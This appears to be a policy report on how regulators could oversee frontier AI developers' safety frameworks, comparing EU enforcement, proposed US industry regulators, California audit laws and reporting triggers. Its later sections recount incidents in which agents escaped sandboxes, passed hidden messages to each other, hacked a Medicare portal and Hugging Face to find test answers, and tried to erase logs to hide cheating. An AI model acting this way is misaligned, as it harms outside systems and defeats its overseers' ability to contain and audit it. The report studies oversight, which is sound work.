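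The Commission's public language became tougher in September. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the attacks. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Constantin notes that her own publication had not verified the report.

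The two companies have a good legal defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and both sets of attacks happened during tests. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply in the testing phase but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

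The official's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that attacks an outside company does harm outside the laboratory. It is weaker as law, because the exemption depends on what the developer was doing and when, not on whether the test went wrong. The Commission could still cite Article 55, which requires developers to reduce risks that arise from "development" as well as from release and use. The exemption also protects a company much less when it is testing a model it already sells. The EU's courts may have to decide, and if the companies won, the Commission would lose part of its power over the kind of accident that made enforcement urgent.

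By mid-October the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Mätzler's article of 2 December was still mainly about the August requests. By then the AI Office had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It cannot yet enforce the rules against some models, because those on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

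### Will the Commission use its strongest powers?

The adequacy test is vague, which gives some reason for doubt. A code is adequate if it covers the developers' obligations, but those obligations are broad, so a code could address every subject in Article 55 and still require little on each. The same vagueness lets the Commission raise its expectations as testing improves, as ACMA did with the telecommunications code. The vagueness is more troubling for individual frameworks, because the Act doesn't require any verdict on them to be published. The AI Office could be accepting a lenient definition of "acceptable" risk from one company and a strict one from another, and outsiders would struggle to find out.

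The office's size is a more practical problem. In June 2026 it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The first security inquiry covered about 10 companies, so the unit had roughly four specialists per company. The American aviation regulator's team overseeing Boeing was about as large as the safety unit, and the regulator did not understand the software behind the 737 MAX crashes.

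The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office, because it can hire outside experts, call on the scientific panel and examine a model directly. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds. But Virkkunen has said that the models are becoming harder to evaluate, and a thorough evaluation of one could occupy much of the unit. Under the July 2026 amendment, the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is subject to the EU's normal budget process, so it doesn't guarantee a particular number of staff.

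Political pressure is harder to measure. In April 2025 the American government urged the Commission to abandon the code, and President Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that the Commission's new powers could worsen its already tense relationship with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Europe has its own reasons for caution, since many of its businesses depend on American models and would suffer if the Commission withdrew one from the market.

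So far, this pressure does not seem to have stopped the Commission from acting. When the EU's lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, they postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but left the start date for enforcement against general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission sent its first requests about three weeks after its enforcement powers began, and American companies were among the recipients.

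Requests for information, however, are the easiest of the powers to use. They need little staff time, cost Europe's economy almost nothing and leave every model on sale. In the earlier bargaining example, k is small for a request for information and very large for a recall. Before enforcement began, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the office's first choices would influence whether developers treated the code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. Developers would learn more about those choices from a full evaluation of one company's model, followed by a demand for better safeguards, than from another public reminder that the Commission can order a recall.

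## Which proposals would put a regulator behind AI developers' rules?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic temporarily disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by placing export controls on them, without any law written for that purpose. OpenAI made significant changes to its next model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these moves excessive, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

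The government had intervened on its own motion, but it used export law rather than any published AI safety standard, so developers couldn't tell what would satisfy officials next time. Several proposals would replace such improvised orders with a permanent system. They differ on who writes the rules, who pays, and whether an official could change a rule without a developer's request.

### A FINRA for AI

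Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed on 14 July 2026 that the United States set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Industry would pay for it, independent technical experts would sit on its board, and the federal government would oversee it. Under Google's version, as described in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), developers would at first voluntarily submit each model up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to go through it before releasing a model in the United States.

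Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the government would fund the regulator, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do. In early December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still described a FINRA for AI as one of several ideas under discussion.

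Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's plan, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The bargaining models may explain why rivals might agree on such a plan. After June, a company that refused an industry body could no longer expect to be left alone, so moderately strict rules became more attractive. The companies may also expect a lot of influence over a body they pay for.

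Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, has proposed the most detailed design. In April he argued for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), and in July he set out its structure in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Any company with a model trained with 10^26 or more computing operations would have to obey the SRO's rules, including foreign companies, which could not vote on them. A federal agency would supervise the SRO. The agency would also decide which companies count as frontier developers, because the established companies would have an interest in defining the term to suit themselves.

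In April, Thomas proposed giving each member company a seat on the SRO's board and funding the SRO through fees from developers. In July, he proposed instead that the companies elect a smaller number of board members and that independent members outnumber these by two or three. (FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from industry.) A new independent member would need the support of a majority of both groups. The funding would come from a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no single developer could use its contribution as leverage.

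The supervising agency could ask the SRO for a rule on a particular subject by a legal deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO didn't respond adequately. Every SRO rule would also need the agency's approval. Thomas modeled the first power on that of FERC, the energy regulator, and the second on the SEC's.

This combination should work better than either power alone. In the earlier bargaining example, suppose that ordering a draft is as bad for the regulator as losing one point of strictness, and that it succeeds only 30 per cent of the time because the industry can submit a weak text. The industry can then keep the regulator from acting by first adopting a code of strictness 6.7. If the regulator's power to write its own rule raises the chance of success to 60 per cent, the industry needs a code of strictness 8.3.

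Those figures assume that the regulator could actually write the rule. Thomas would build the supervising agency from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main group of AI testers. He would require the agency to take public comments on its requests, give reasons for its rules and defend them in court, and he would limit which subjects it could change. These are sensible protections against a politicised agency, but each makes the power slower and more expensive to use.

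Political control is a serious problem for any strong public power of this kind. Thomas relies on the SRO's board for independence because, he notes, the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The board could keep writing good rules under a hostile president, but it couldn't make the supervising agency act when the board was too lenient. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress in AI. An agency under a president with that view might never write a rule of its own.

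The SRO's staff would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Models, including those a company uses only internally, would have to pass safety tests before deployment. A company could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. The agency could also act directly against a developer, or punish the SRO for failing to enforce its rules.

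Thomas expects the companies to want strict enforcement against their rivals, since each rule burdens some of them more than others. That may be true of particular rules, but with perhaps a dozen members, a company that demands harsh treatment of a rival may soon have its own model under review, so the members could start going easy on each other. His proposal to license the safety officers who sign off on tests might help more, because an officer who could lose their licence would have a personal reason to resist pressure from management.

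### What finance teaches about industry regulators

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He also worries about a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

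Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the FINRA model may transfer badly to AI. FINRA, which the SEC oversees, enforces both industry-written rules and securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century. Federal law has nothing comparable for AI, so an AI version would have to invent most of the standards it enforced. They also quote Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, which found "little evidence" that FINRA can police brokers adequately even with SEC oversight.

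FINRA and its predecessor have sometimes failed, as in the price-fixing scandal of the 1990s and the enormous fraud that Bernard Madoff ran from a member firm. But the SEC also missed Madoff's fraud despite repeated warnings, so the case is at least as much a reason to doubt government inspectors as industry ones.

Thomas replies that a new organisation can learn from these failures. After the price-fixing scandal, the SEC required more public members on governing boards, and after Madoff, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. A dozen AI developers would also be much easier to watch than the more than 3,000 firms that FINRA oversees. His best argument is that a government agency would struggle to hire the right staff. Congress could in theory give an agency the same money and freedom, but he doubts that it would ever let civil servants earn the roughly $1 million a year that good AI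 engineers command. Thomas also says that the SEC has repeatedly concluded that the advantages of SROs outweigh their known weaknesses. However, the SEC would have to do much more work itself if it concluded otherwise.

Steele and Thomas disagree less than they seem to, because Thomas also wants a law, compulsory membership and a public supervisor with the final say. Their difference matters most if the industry body comes first and the law never follows. Thomas suggests that, before Congress acts, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the body's standards. Google's plan also begins voluntarily. Under either plan, the companies could gain the respectability of having a regulator with little of the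 discipline, and could then tell Congress that a law was unnecessary.

Steele's worry about established companies is also partly right. Thomas answers that compliance would cost little for a company that already spends billions of dollars on computing, so the rules are less likely to keep out a well-funded newcomer. But a rule can favour one kind of company over another without costing much overall. For example, a requirement to monitor every user is easy for a company that sells access through its own servers, but may be impossible for one that publishes its model for anyone to download. Under Thomas's plan, businesses using downloadable models would answer to the supervising agency and have no vote in the SRO.

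In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) objects that AI companies are warning about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. She wants workers and civil society to have a say. An SRO could give them seats among its independent board members, but under Thomas's scheme the industry's representatives would have to approve those members. That would tend to exclude the industry's harshest critics, the people Ayres and Braithwaite thought could stop a regulator from getting too close to the firms.

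Other critics think an SRO would have too much power. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that if developers had to join an SRO before releasing a model, expulsion could shut a developer out of the market. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) calls an SRO a middle option between free markets and top-down control, and notes that FINRA has its own equivalent of administrative judges. The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give private bodies. According to Thomas, an SRO's rules therefore can't take effect without government approval, and some courts have suggested that the supervisor must also be able to edit them. Objections to private power thus also support the case for a stronger public supervisor.

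Antitrust law might also prevent a voluntary version from working. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, an article on industry self-regulation, identifies antitrust law as the main legal limit. If rival developers privately agree to delay their models for more testing, customers or prosecutors could accuse them of restricting competition. Thomas proposes that Congress create an exception for cooperation on safety.

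### Keeping the industry's money away from the standards

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, think choosing a FINRA-style body matters less than how the government designs it. They compare AI companies paying their own evaluators to banks paying for credit ratings on the investments they sold, an arrangement that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A public majority on the board helps, but they warn that those members may develop conflicts of interest over time and adopt the industry's point of view.

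They would split the work in three from the start. One body would write the specifications for what counts as a safe or properly tested model, another would maintain shared testing tools, and others would carry out the evaluations. AI companies could pay for the tools, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons, but should not fund the body that writes the specifications.

Thomas's SRO would fail this condition, because the same organisation would write the rules and test models against them. His charge on computing power wouldn't solve the problem either, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also develop AI models. They would be paying for the body that writes their rules, even if no single company controlled the budget. Meeting the condition strictly would probably require taxes or charitable donations, which are less reliable. A mandatory charge that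 a government agency collected and paid out might be a reasonable compromise, though critics could still call it the industry's money.

The Council proposal also calls for guaranteed access to models. At present, a company decides for each release what outside testers may see, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Even a regulator with every legal power could miss a danger if it saw only what the developer chose to show it. But with better access, the evaluator would hold unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make it one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. FINRA has never faced this risk because its examinations don't produce information that other countries' militaries could use.

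Tests of AI models are also less mature than the rules that FINRA enforces. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that a certificate soon becomes unreliable if the system keeps changing. A rule requiring a model to pass a particular test might therefore need replacing within months. This is a fairly good argument for letting technical staff draft the rules, as Thomas proposes, and for requiring them to review the rules on a schedule instead of waiting for someone to notice that a test no longer works.

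### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the results it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires each AI company to buy the services of one. The private regulators would compete on cost and method. In theory, this competition would give them a reason to invent better ways of checking AI systems, and the government would only have to judge whether each one was producing the required results.

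The obvious danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a private regulator has five clients paying equal fees and could win a sixth by relaxing its standards, but would lose its licence and all its clients if the government caught it. Relaxing raises its expected income as long as the chance of losing the licence is below one in six. If it has two clients and could win a third, the threshold is one in three. There are only a dozen or so frontier developers, so most private regulators would have very few clients and a particularly strong temptation to relax their standards.

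The government therefore has to be good at catching leniency. Thomas considers a version in which an expert group sets the required results and licenses auditors, who must approve a model before a company can deploy it. To check the auditors' work, the group would have to develop and run its own tests, repeating that work. He concludes that an SRO might as well do the audits itself. That may be too quick, because the group could test only a random sample of models. But sampling works poorly for rare disasters, because a lenient regulator could go years without a visible failure.

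California's legislature considered a proposal closer to this than what it eventually passed. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of Senate Bill 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards based on the law and advanced standards based on the best emerging practice. Thomas wrote in April, while the bill was pending, that companies verified under it could gain protection from liability.

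The governor signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which drops the commission. Instead, California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so it helps a careful developer without giving it a safe harbour.

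An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, but the amount can't depend on the result. The agency must write procedures for suspending auditors who have conflicts of interest, keep poor records or behave in ways that cast doubt on their competence. Designated auditors must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their standards and funding.

A companion law deals with auditors who don't seek that designation. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) says that from 1 January 2029, anyone auditing an AI system for compliance with California law must register with the same agency. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. People can report misconduct to the agency, which may investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

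The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, accurately calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". The two laws regulate auditors, and neither makes a developer improve a weak safety framework. For now, a developer that expects a poor audit report can avoid asking for one. The laws could still become useful if another law required audits, as Illinois's will from 2028. California would then have a list of auditors it had already vetted and a way to remove bad ones.

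### Minimum standards and orders to stop

Congress could instead set duties for developers directly. Anthropic privately circulated a draft of such a bill among lawmakers, and Politico published it in October 2026. The bill would have made developers test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review each developer. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that companies could pay the evaluators who checked their models.

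The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model.

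*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The June orders support that view, since officials had got a model switched off without going to a judge. Asking a court first isn't unreasonable in itself, because a mistaken order could do a company enormous damage, but the high threshold is harder to defend. If an evaluator found that a company had stopped using an important safeguard but could not show that a catastrophe was near, the department would know about the problem and have no power under that provision to fix it. Anthropic said on 20 October that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

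On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that went further. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test advanced models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. If a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up, officials could stop the company from training or using it. States could pass stricter laws, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state laws.

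InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggested for the law. This is consistent with his view that a company can be more cautious when its competitors must be equally cautious. It also shows that a company's voluntary rules are a poor guide to what it would accept in law. Some critics wanted more, including Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed permanently banning AI too powerful for humans to control.

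The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original version would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws. A weak federal standard would then do less damage, because New York or California could still add to it.

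Two other plans combine public minimum standards with frameworks that developers write themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, published its blueprint in August 2026. On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI regulator that could penalise developers. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and face independent evaluation. Parliament would have to pass a law before the regulator could fine anyone.

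A public minimum solves the main problem with the American state laws, which a company can satisfy with a framework that promises almost nothing. How well the minimum works depends on who can raise it. If only a legislature can, it will probably fall behind the technology. A regulator could raise it within months, but companies would want limits on that power, and the regulator might be slow to use it, as Australia's telecommunications regulator was.

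### Promises made at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Under the accord itself, a company that breaks its promise faces only embarrassment.

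Amodei welcomed the accord but argued, according to InfoCom, that one company breaking its voluntary promises could be enough to endanger the public. Any code for dangerous products has this weakness, because compliance by most firms doesn't prevent harm from one that breaks the code.

The accord may matter in court, because a company that publicly promised an independent audit and never got one would be open to a claim that it misled the public. California is already suing OpenAI partly for allegedly misleading the public about its precautions. But such a claim would depend on consumer protection law and on proof that the company had misled people, and it would not give the companies an agreed standard to meet.

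Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Clayton supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The Force is due to report by 1 February 2027. It could recommend any of the arrangements described here, but its recommendations wouldn't bind developers.

### Who could act without being asked?

The table compares the main designs. Some plans are still only outlines, so a few entries describe what is likely rather than settled.

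| Design | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Who can override them | Who pays | A firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with government agencies and laboratories | Unsettled | Unsettled | Industry | Free to do so at first; later could not release models in the US |
| Thomas's SRO | SRO staff and board | A federal agency | The same agency | Sellers of computing power | Membership is compulsory for US developers |
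| Regulatory market | Competing private regulators | The government licenses the regulators | The government, by withdrawing licences | AI companies | Breaks the law |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Each developer; auditors choose their methods | Nobody approves a framework | Nobody | Companies that choose an audit | Nothing happens |
| Anthropic's October draft | Each developer, on subjects set by law | No general approval of plans | A judge can block a model | Developers pay evaluators | Breaks the law |
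| Public minimum standards | Each developer, above a minimum | Depends on the law | Whoever sets the minimum | Taxpayers or a charge on industry | Penalties |
| White House accord | Each company | Nobody | Nobody | Each company | Nothing happens |

Suppose a developer deletes an expensive safeguard from its framework and then follows the new text exactly. It isn't about to release a model, nobody has been hurt, and nobody has complained. Under Thomas's plan, the supervising agency could ask the SRO for a rule requiring the safeguard, set a deadline, and write the rule itself if the SRO refused. This is a true own-motion power over the rules. The agency could then enforce the new rule directly against developers.

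Google's proposed review body could fail a model before release, but it couldn't intervene on its own motion because it would have to wait for the developer to submit something. It would probably have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. A FINRA-style plan could add the power to intervene by giving the SEC the same authority over AI rules that it has over FINRA's. Bessent's plan might do that, since his regulator would report to the SEC, but reporting to the SEC wouldn't by itself let the SEC change the rules.

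In a regulatory market, the government could threaten a private regulator's licence if the developer's other safeguards no longer produced the required results. That might work, but the regulator could reply that the results were still acceptable, and nobody would know whether that was true until something went wrong. California's agency could do less. It could remove an auditor who approved false records, but if a company weakened its own framework and an honest auditor confirmed that the company was following it, the agency would have no grounds for complaint against either.

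Anthropic's October draft contained an own-motion power, because it let the Commerce Department go to court without waiting for a complaint. But the power applied to emergencies involving one model and would rarely apply when a developer deleted a safeguard. Amodei's later outline would let officials intervene earlier, once a model's capabilities had outgrown its protections and before it left the company. The outline's effect would depend on who set the limits and whether officials could revise them.

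Under a public minimum standard, a regulator with the power to open its own investigations could act at once if the standard required the deleted safeguard. Otherwise, the regulator would need a separate power to raise the standard, which a law could easily leave out even if it let the regulator impose large fines and employ a staff of investigators. Under the White House accord, no official could require the company to restore the safeguard.

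## What should make a regulator act on an AI safety framework unasked?

A regulator that can act without a complaint must still find out that something is wrong, and two incidents in 2026 show how difficult that can be. In June, an OpenAI agent, an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, and the government did not know until September. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face after several warning signs inside the company.

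### Six triggers

| Trigger | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Likely false alarm | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious incident or near miss | Logs of what the model did and which barriers it passed | The developer, sometimes the victim | A model looks up a test answer on a public website | Questions within days, and an order to keep records |
| A departure from the published framework | The framework, and records of tests and decisions | The developer and its staff | Ambiguous wording | A request for a written explanation |
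| An amendment that weakens the framework | The old and new texts | Anyone | A better safeguard replaces an old one | A request for reasons, with the old safeguard kept meanwhile |
| An outside evaluation that contradicts the developer | Both sets of results, and how each side tested | The evaluator and the developer | The two sides tested under different conditions | A joint repeat of the test |
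| New capabilities that the framework doesn't cover | Results near or above its highest threshold | Mostly the developer | A higher score without more danger | A review of the framework by a deadline |
| Refusal to publish or to give access | A missing document or unanswered request | The regulator | A real dispute about security | A short final deadline, then an order |

Parts of this list come from the Australian government. According to Information Age, the regulator the government announced on 10 November could penalise companies that breach their safety obligations, refuse independent checks or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that an official review of the Medicare breach recommended considering time limits for reporting and exploring protections for companies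 that report near misses. American state laws already punish some departures from a framework. Companies in Australia would also have to follow updated standards, but the announcement did not specify what would make the regulator update them. The triggers for weakened and outdated frameworks are therefore inferences from the telecommunications and state-law cases, as are the first responses in the table.

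"Near miss" is the hardest term to define. OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control during testing. If ten developers each reported that many, a regulator would have about 800 cases to read, or 20 for each member of a unit the size of the EU's AI safety team. Many might be trivial. In a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says that most of the cheating it sees in training involves finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history. Developers could report such cases in a monthly summary. They might need to report immediately only when a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it or uses an outsider's system without permission, whether or not it does any damage.

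Regulators also need to read conflicting evaluations carefully. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. An evaluator who tested the bare model and a developer who tested the product could therefore report opposite results and both be right. The bare model matters more for dangers inside the company, since both of the 2026 incidents involved models running without the usual safeguards.

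For most of these triggers, the developer holds the evidence, and there is a lot of it. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A regulator could not repeat that search, so it would have to check samples. The records may also be unreliable, because OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs to hide cheating.

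### Five steps, from questions to restriction

Most early evidence will be too weak to justify stopping a model, so a regulator needs milder responses. The reply periods and the role of the courts here are suggestions, based partly on the laws in earlier sections.

1. *Questions.* The regulator asks for documents and answers, and orders the company to preserve its records. The company's answer serves as its reply, and no court is necessary unless the company refuses.
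2. *An ordered evaluation.* Independent testers examine the model or the environment that contains it. The company gets a few days to object to the testers or the scope. If it refuses entry, a judge should decide whether officials may force it.
3. *An ordered rewrite.* The regulator identifies a weakness in the framework and sets a deadline for fixing it, as FERC did with NERC's standards. The company should see the evidence and have a chance to answer first, perhaps for the 30 days that ACMA must give an industry.
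4. *An interim rule.* The regulator imposes a temporary requirement on every developer that faces the same danger. It hears objections after the rule begins, and a court can strike the rule down but need not approve it.
5. *Restriction of the model.* The regulator stops the company from training, testing, using or releasing the model. The company can reply within days, and the order lapses unless a court confirms it within about two weeks.

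The European Commission can order emergency restrictions itself, whereas Anthropic's October draft bill would have left the decision to a judge. OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a digest of press reports, found no indication that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had caused harm or malfunctioned before American officials restricted it in June. Letting the regulator issue the order, with a court hearing soon afterwards to decide whether to confirm it, seems a reasonable compromise. A mistaken two-week pause is expensive for a developer, but a court can end it, while nobody can undo an attack that happens before a hearing can be held.

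A regulator need not escalate one step at a time, but it should usually start with questions, partly because evidence can disappear. On 9 September 2026, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it appeared to be making changes that would hinder similar investigations in future, and asked for answers within 15 days. A regulator could send the same letter with an order to preserve records and the threat of a fine for ignoring it.

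### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which it did not intend to release, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare statistics portal without an account or password. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

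Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from papers the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before emailing the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. On 18 September, a briefing for the minister described the breach as low impact and having no regulatory implications. The country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach the next day.

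The incident trigger would have applied, but the regulator would have relied on OpenAI to report the breach. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, counted from 12 August, the government would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have known 14 days earlier, but California's narrow definition of an incident probably wouldn't have covered the breach.

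Neither deadline would have affected the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. It found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search old records. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which had let it warn the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours. If the company's own account is accurate, a legal duty to monitor agents during testing would have helped Australia more than a shorter reporting deadline.

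OpenAI's first report was also wrong on an important point. The September email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that less than three weeks later, the company said the model had retrieved some. The government made a similar mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the agents' activity on three other public websites as "entirely normal". OpenAI later said the agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health system and had obtained settings and logs from a New South Wales crime statistics site.

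Kwon said OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That is good advice, but early reports will contain more errors. A law should require companies to correct these errors and punish only those that are dishonest or careless. A regulator should keep asking questions after the first answer.

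A proportionate response in August would have been to question OpenAI and then get an outside check of how it contained its agents. Restricting ChatGPT in Australia would have been excessive, because the direct damage was minor and customers never had access to the model that caused it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report describes warning signs over about two months before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other in a store of software packages that OpenAI had given them for another purpose. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in that store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

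On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they found agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it had identified and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for answers to the test.

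| Warning | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days | Time from warning to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, agents reach the internet | 29 May | 10 June | 46 days |
| 27 June, security alert | 30 June | 12 July | 14 days |
| 5 July, administrator-level control | 8 July | 20 July | 6 days |

A duty to report near misses could have applied to all three warnings. With a 15-day deadline, however, the second report could have arrived during the attack and the third a week after it. Staff would also have had to recognise a near miss. The people who let the test continue on 27 June might well have decided that the alert wasn't worth reporting. That is a reason to define a near miss by what the model did rather than by how serious staff thought it was.

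It is less certain that a report would have prevented the attack. If a regulator had asked about the events of 5 July, OpenAI could truthfully have answered that it had fixed the known flaws, but the agents got out through a different one. An order to stop the hacking tests until outsiders had checked the containment would probably have worked, but it might have looked like an overreaction to the July report alone. With reports from May and June as well, the regulator would have seen agents escaping their limits repeatedly. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. A regulator could have made the connection only if it had received the earlier, less alarming reports and someone had read them together.

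Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the following day (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's disclosure could therefore have started an investigation, but only after the damage. But Services Australia noticed nothing for almost three months, so a regulator can't rely on victims to report.

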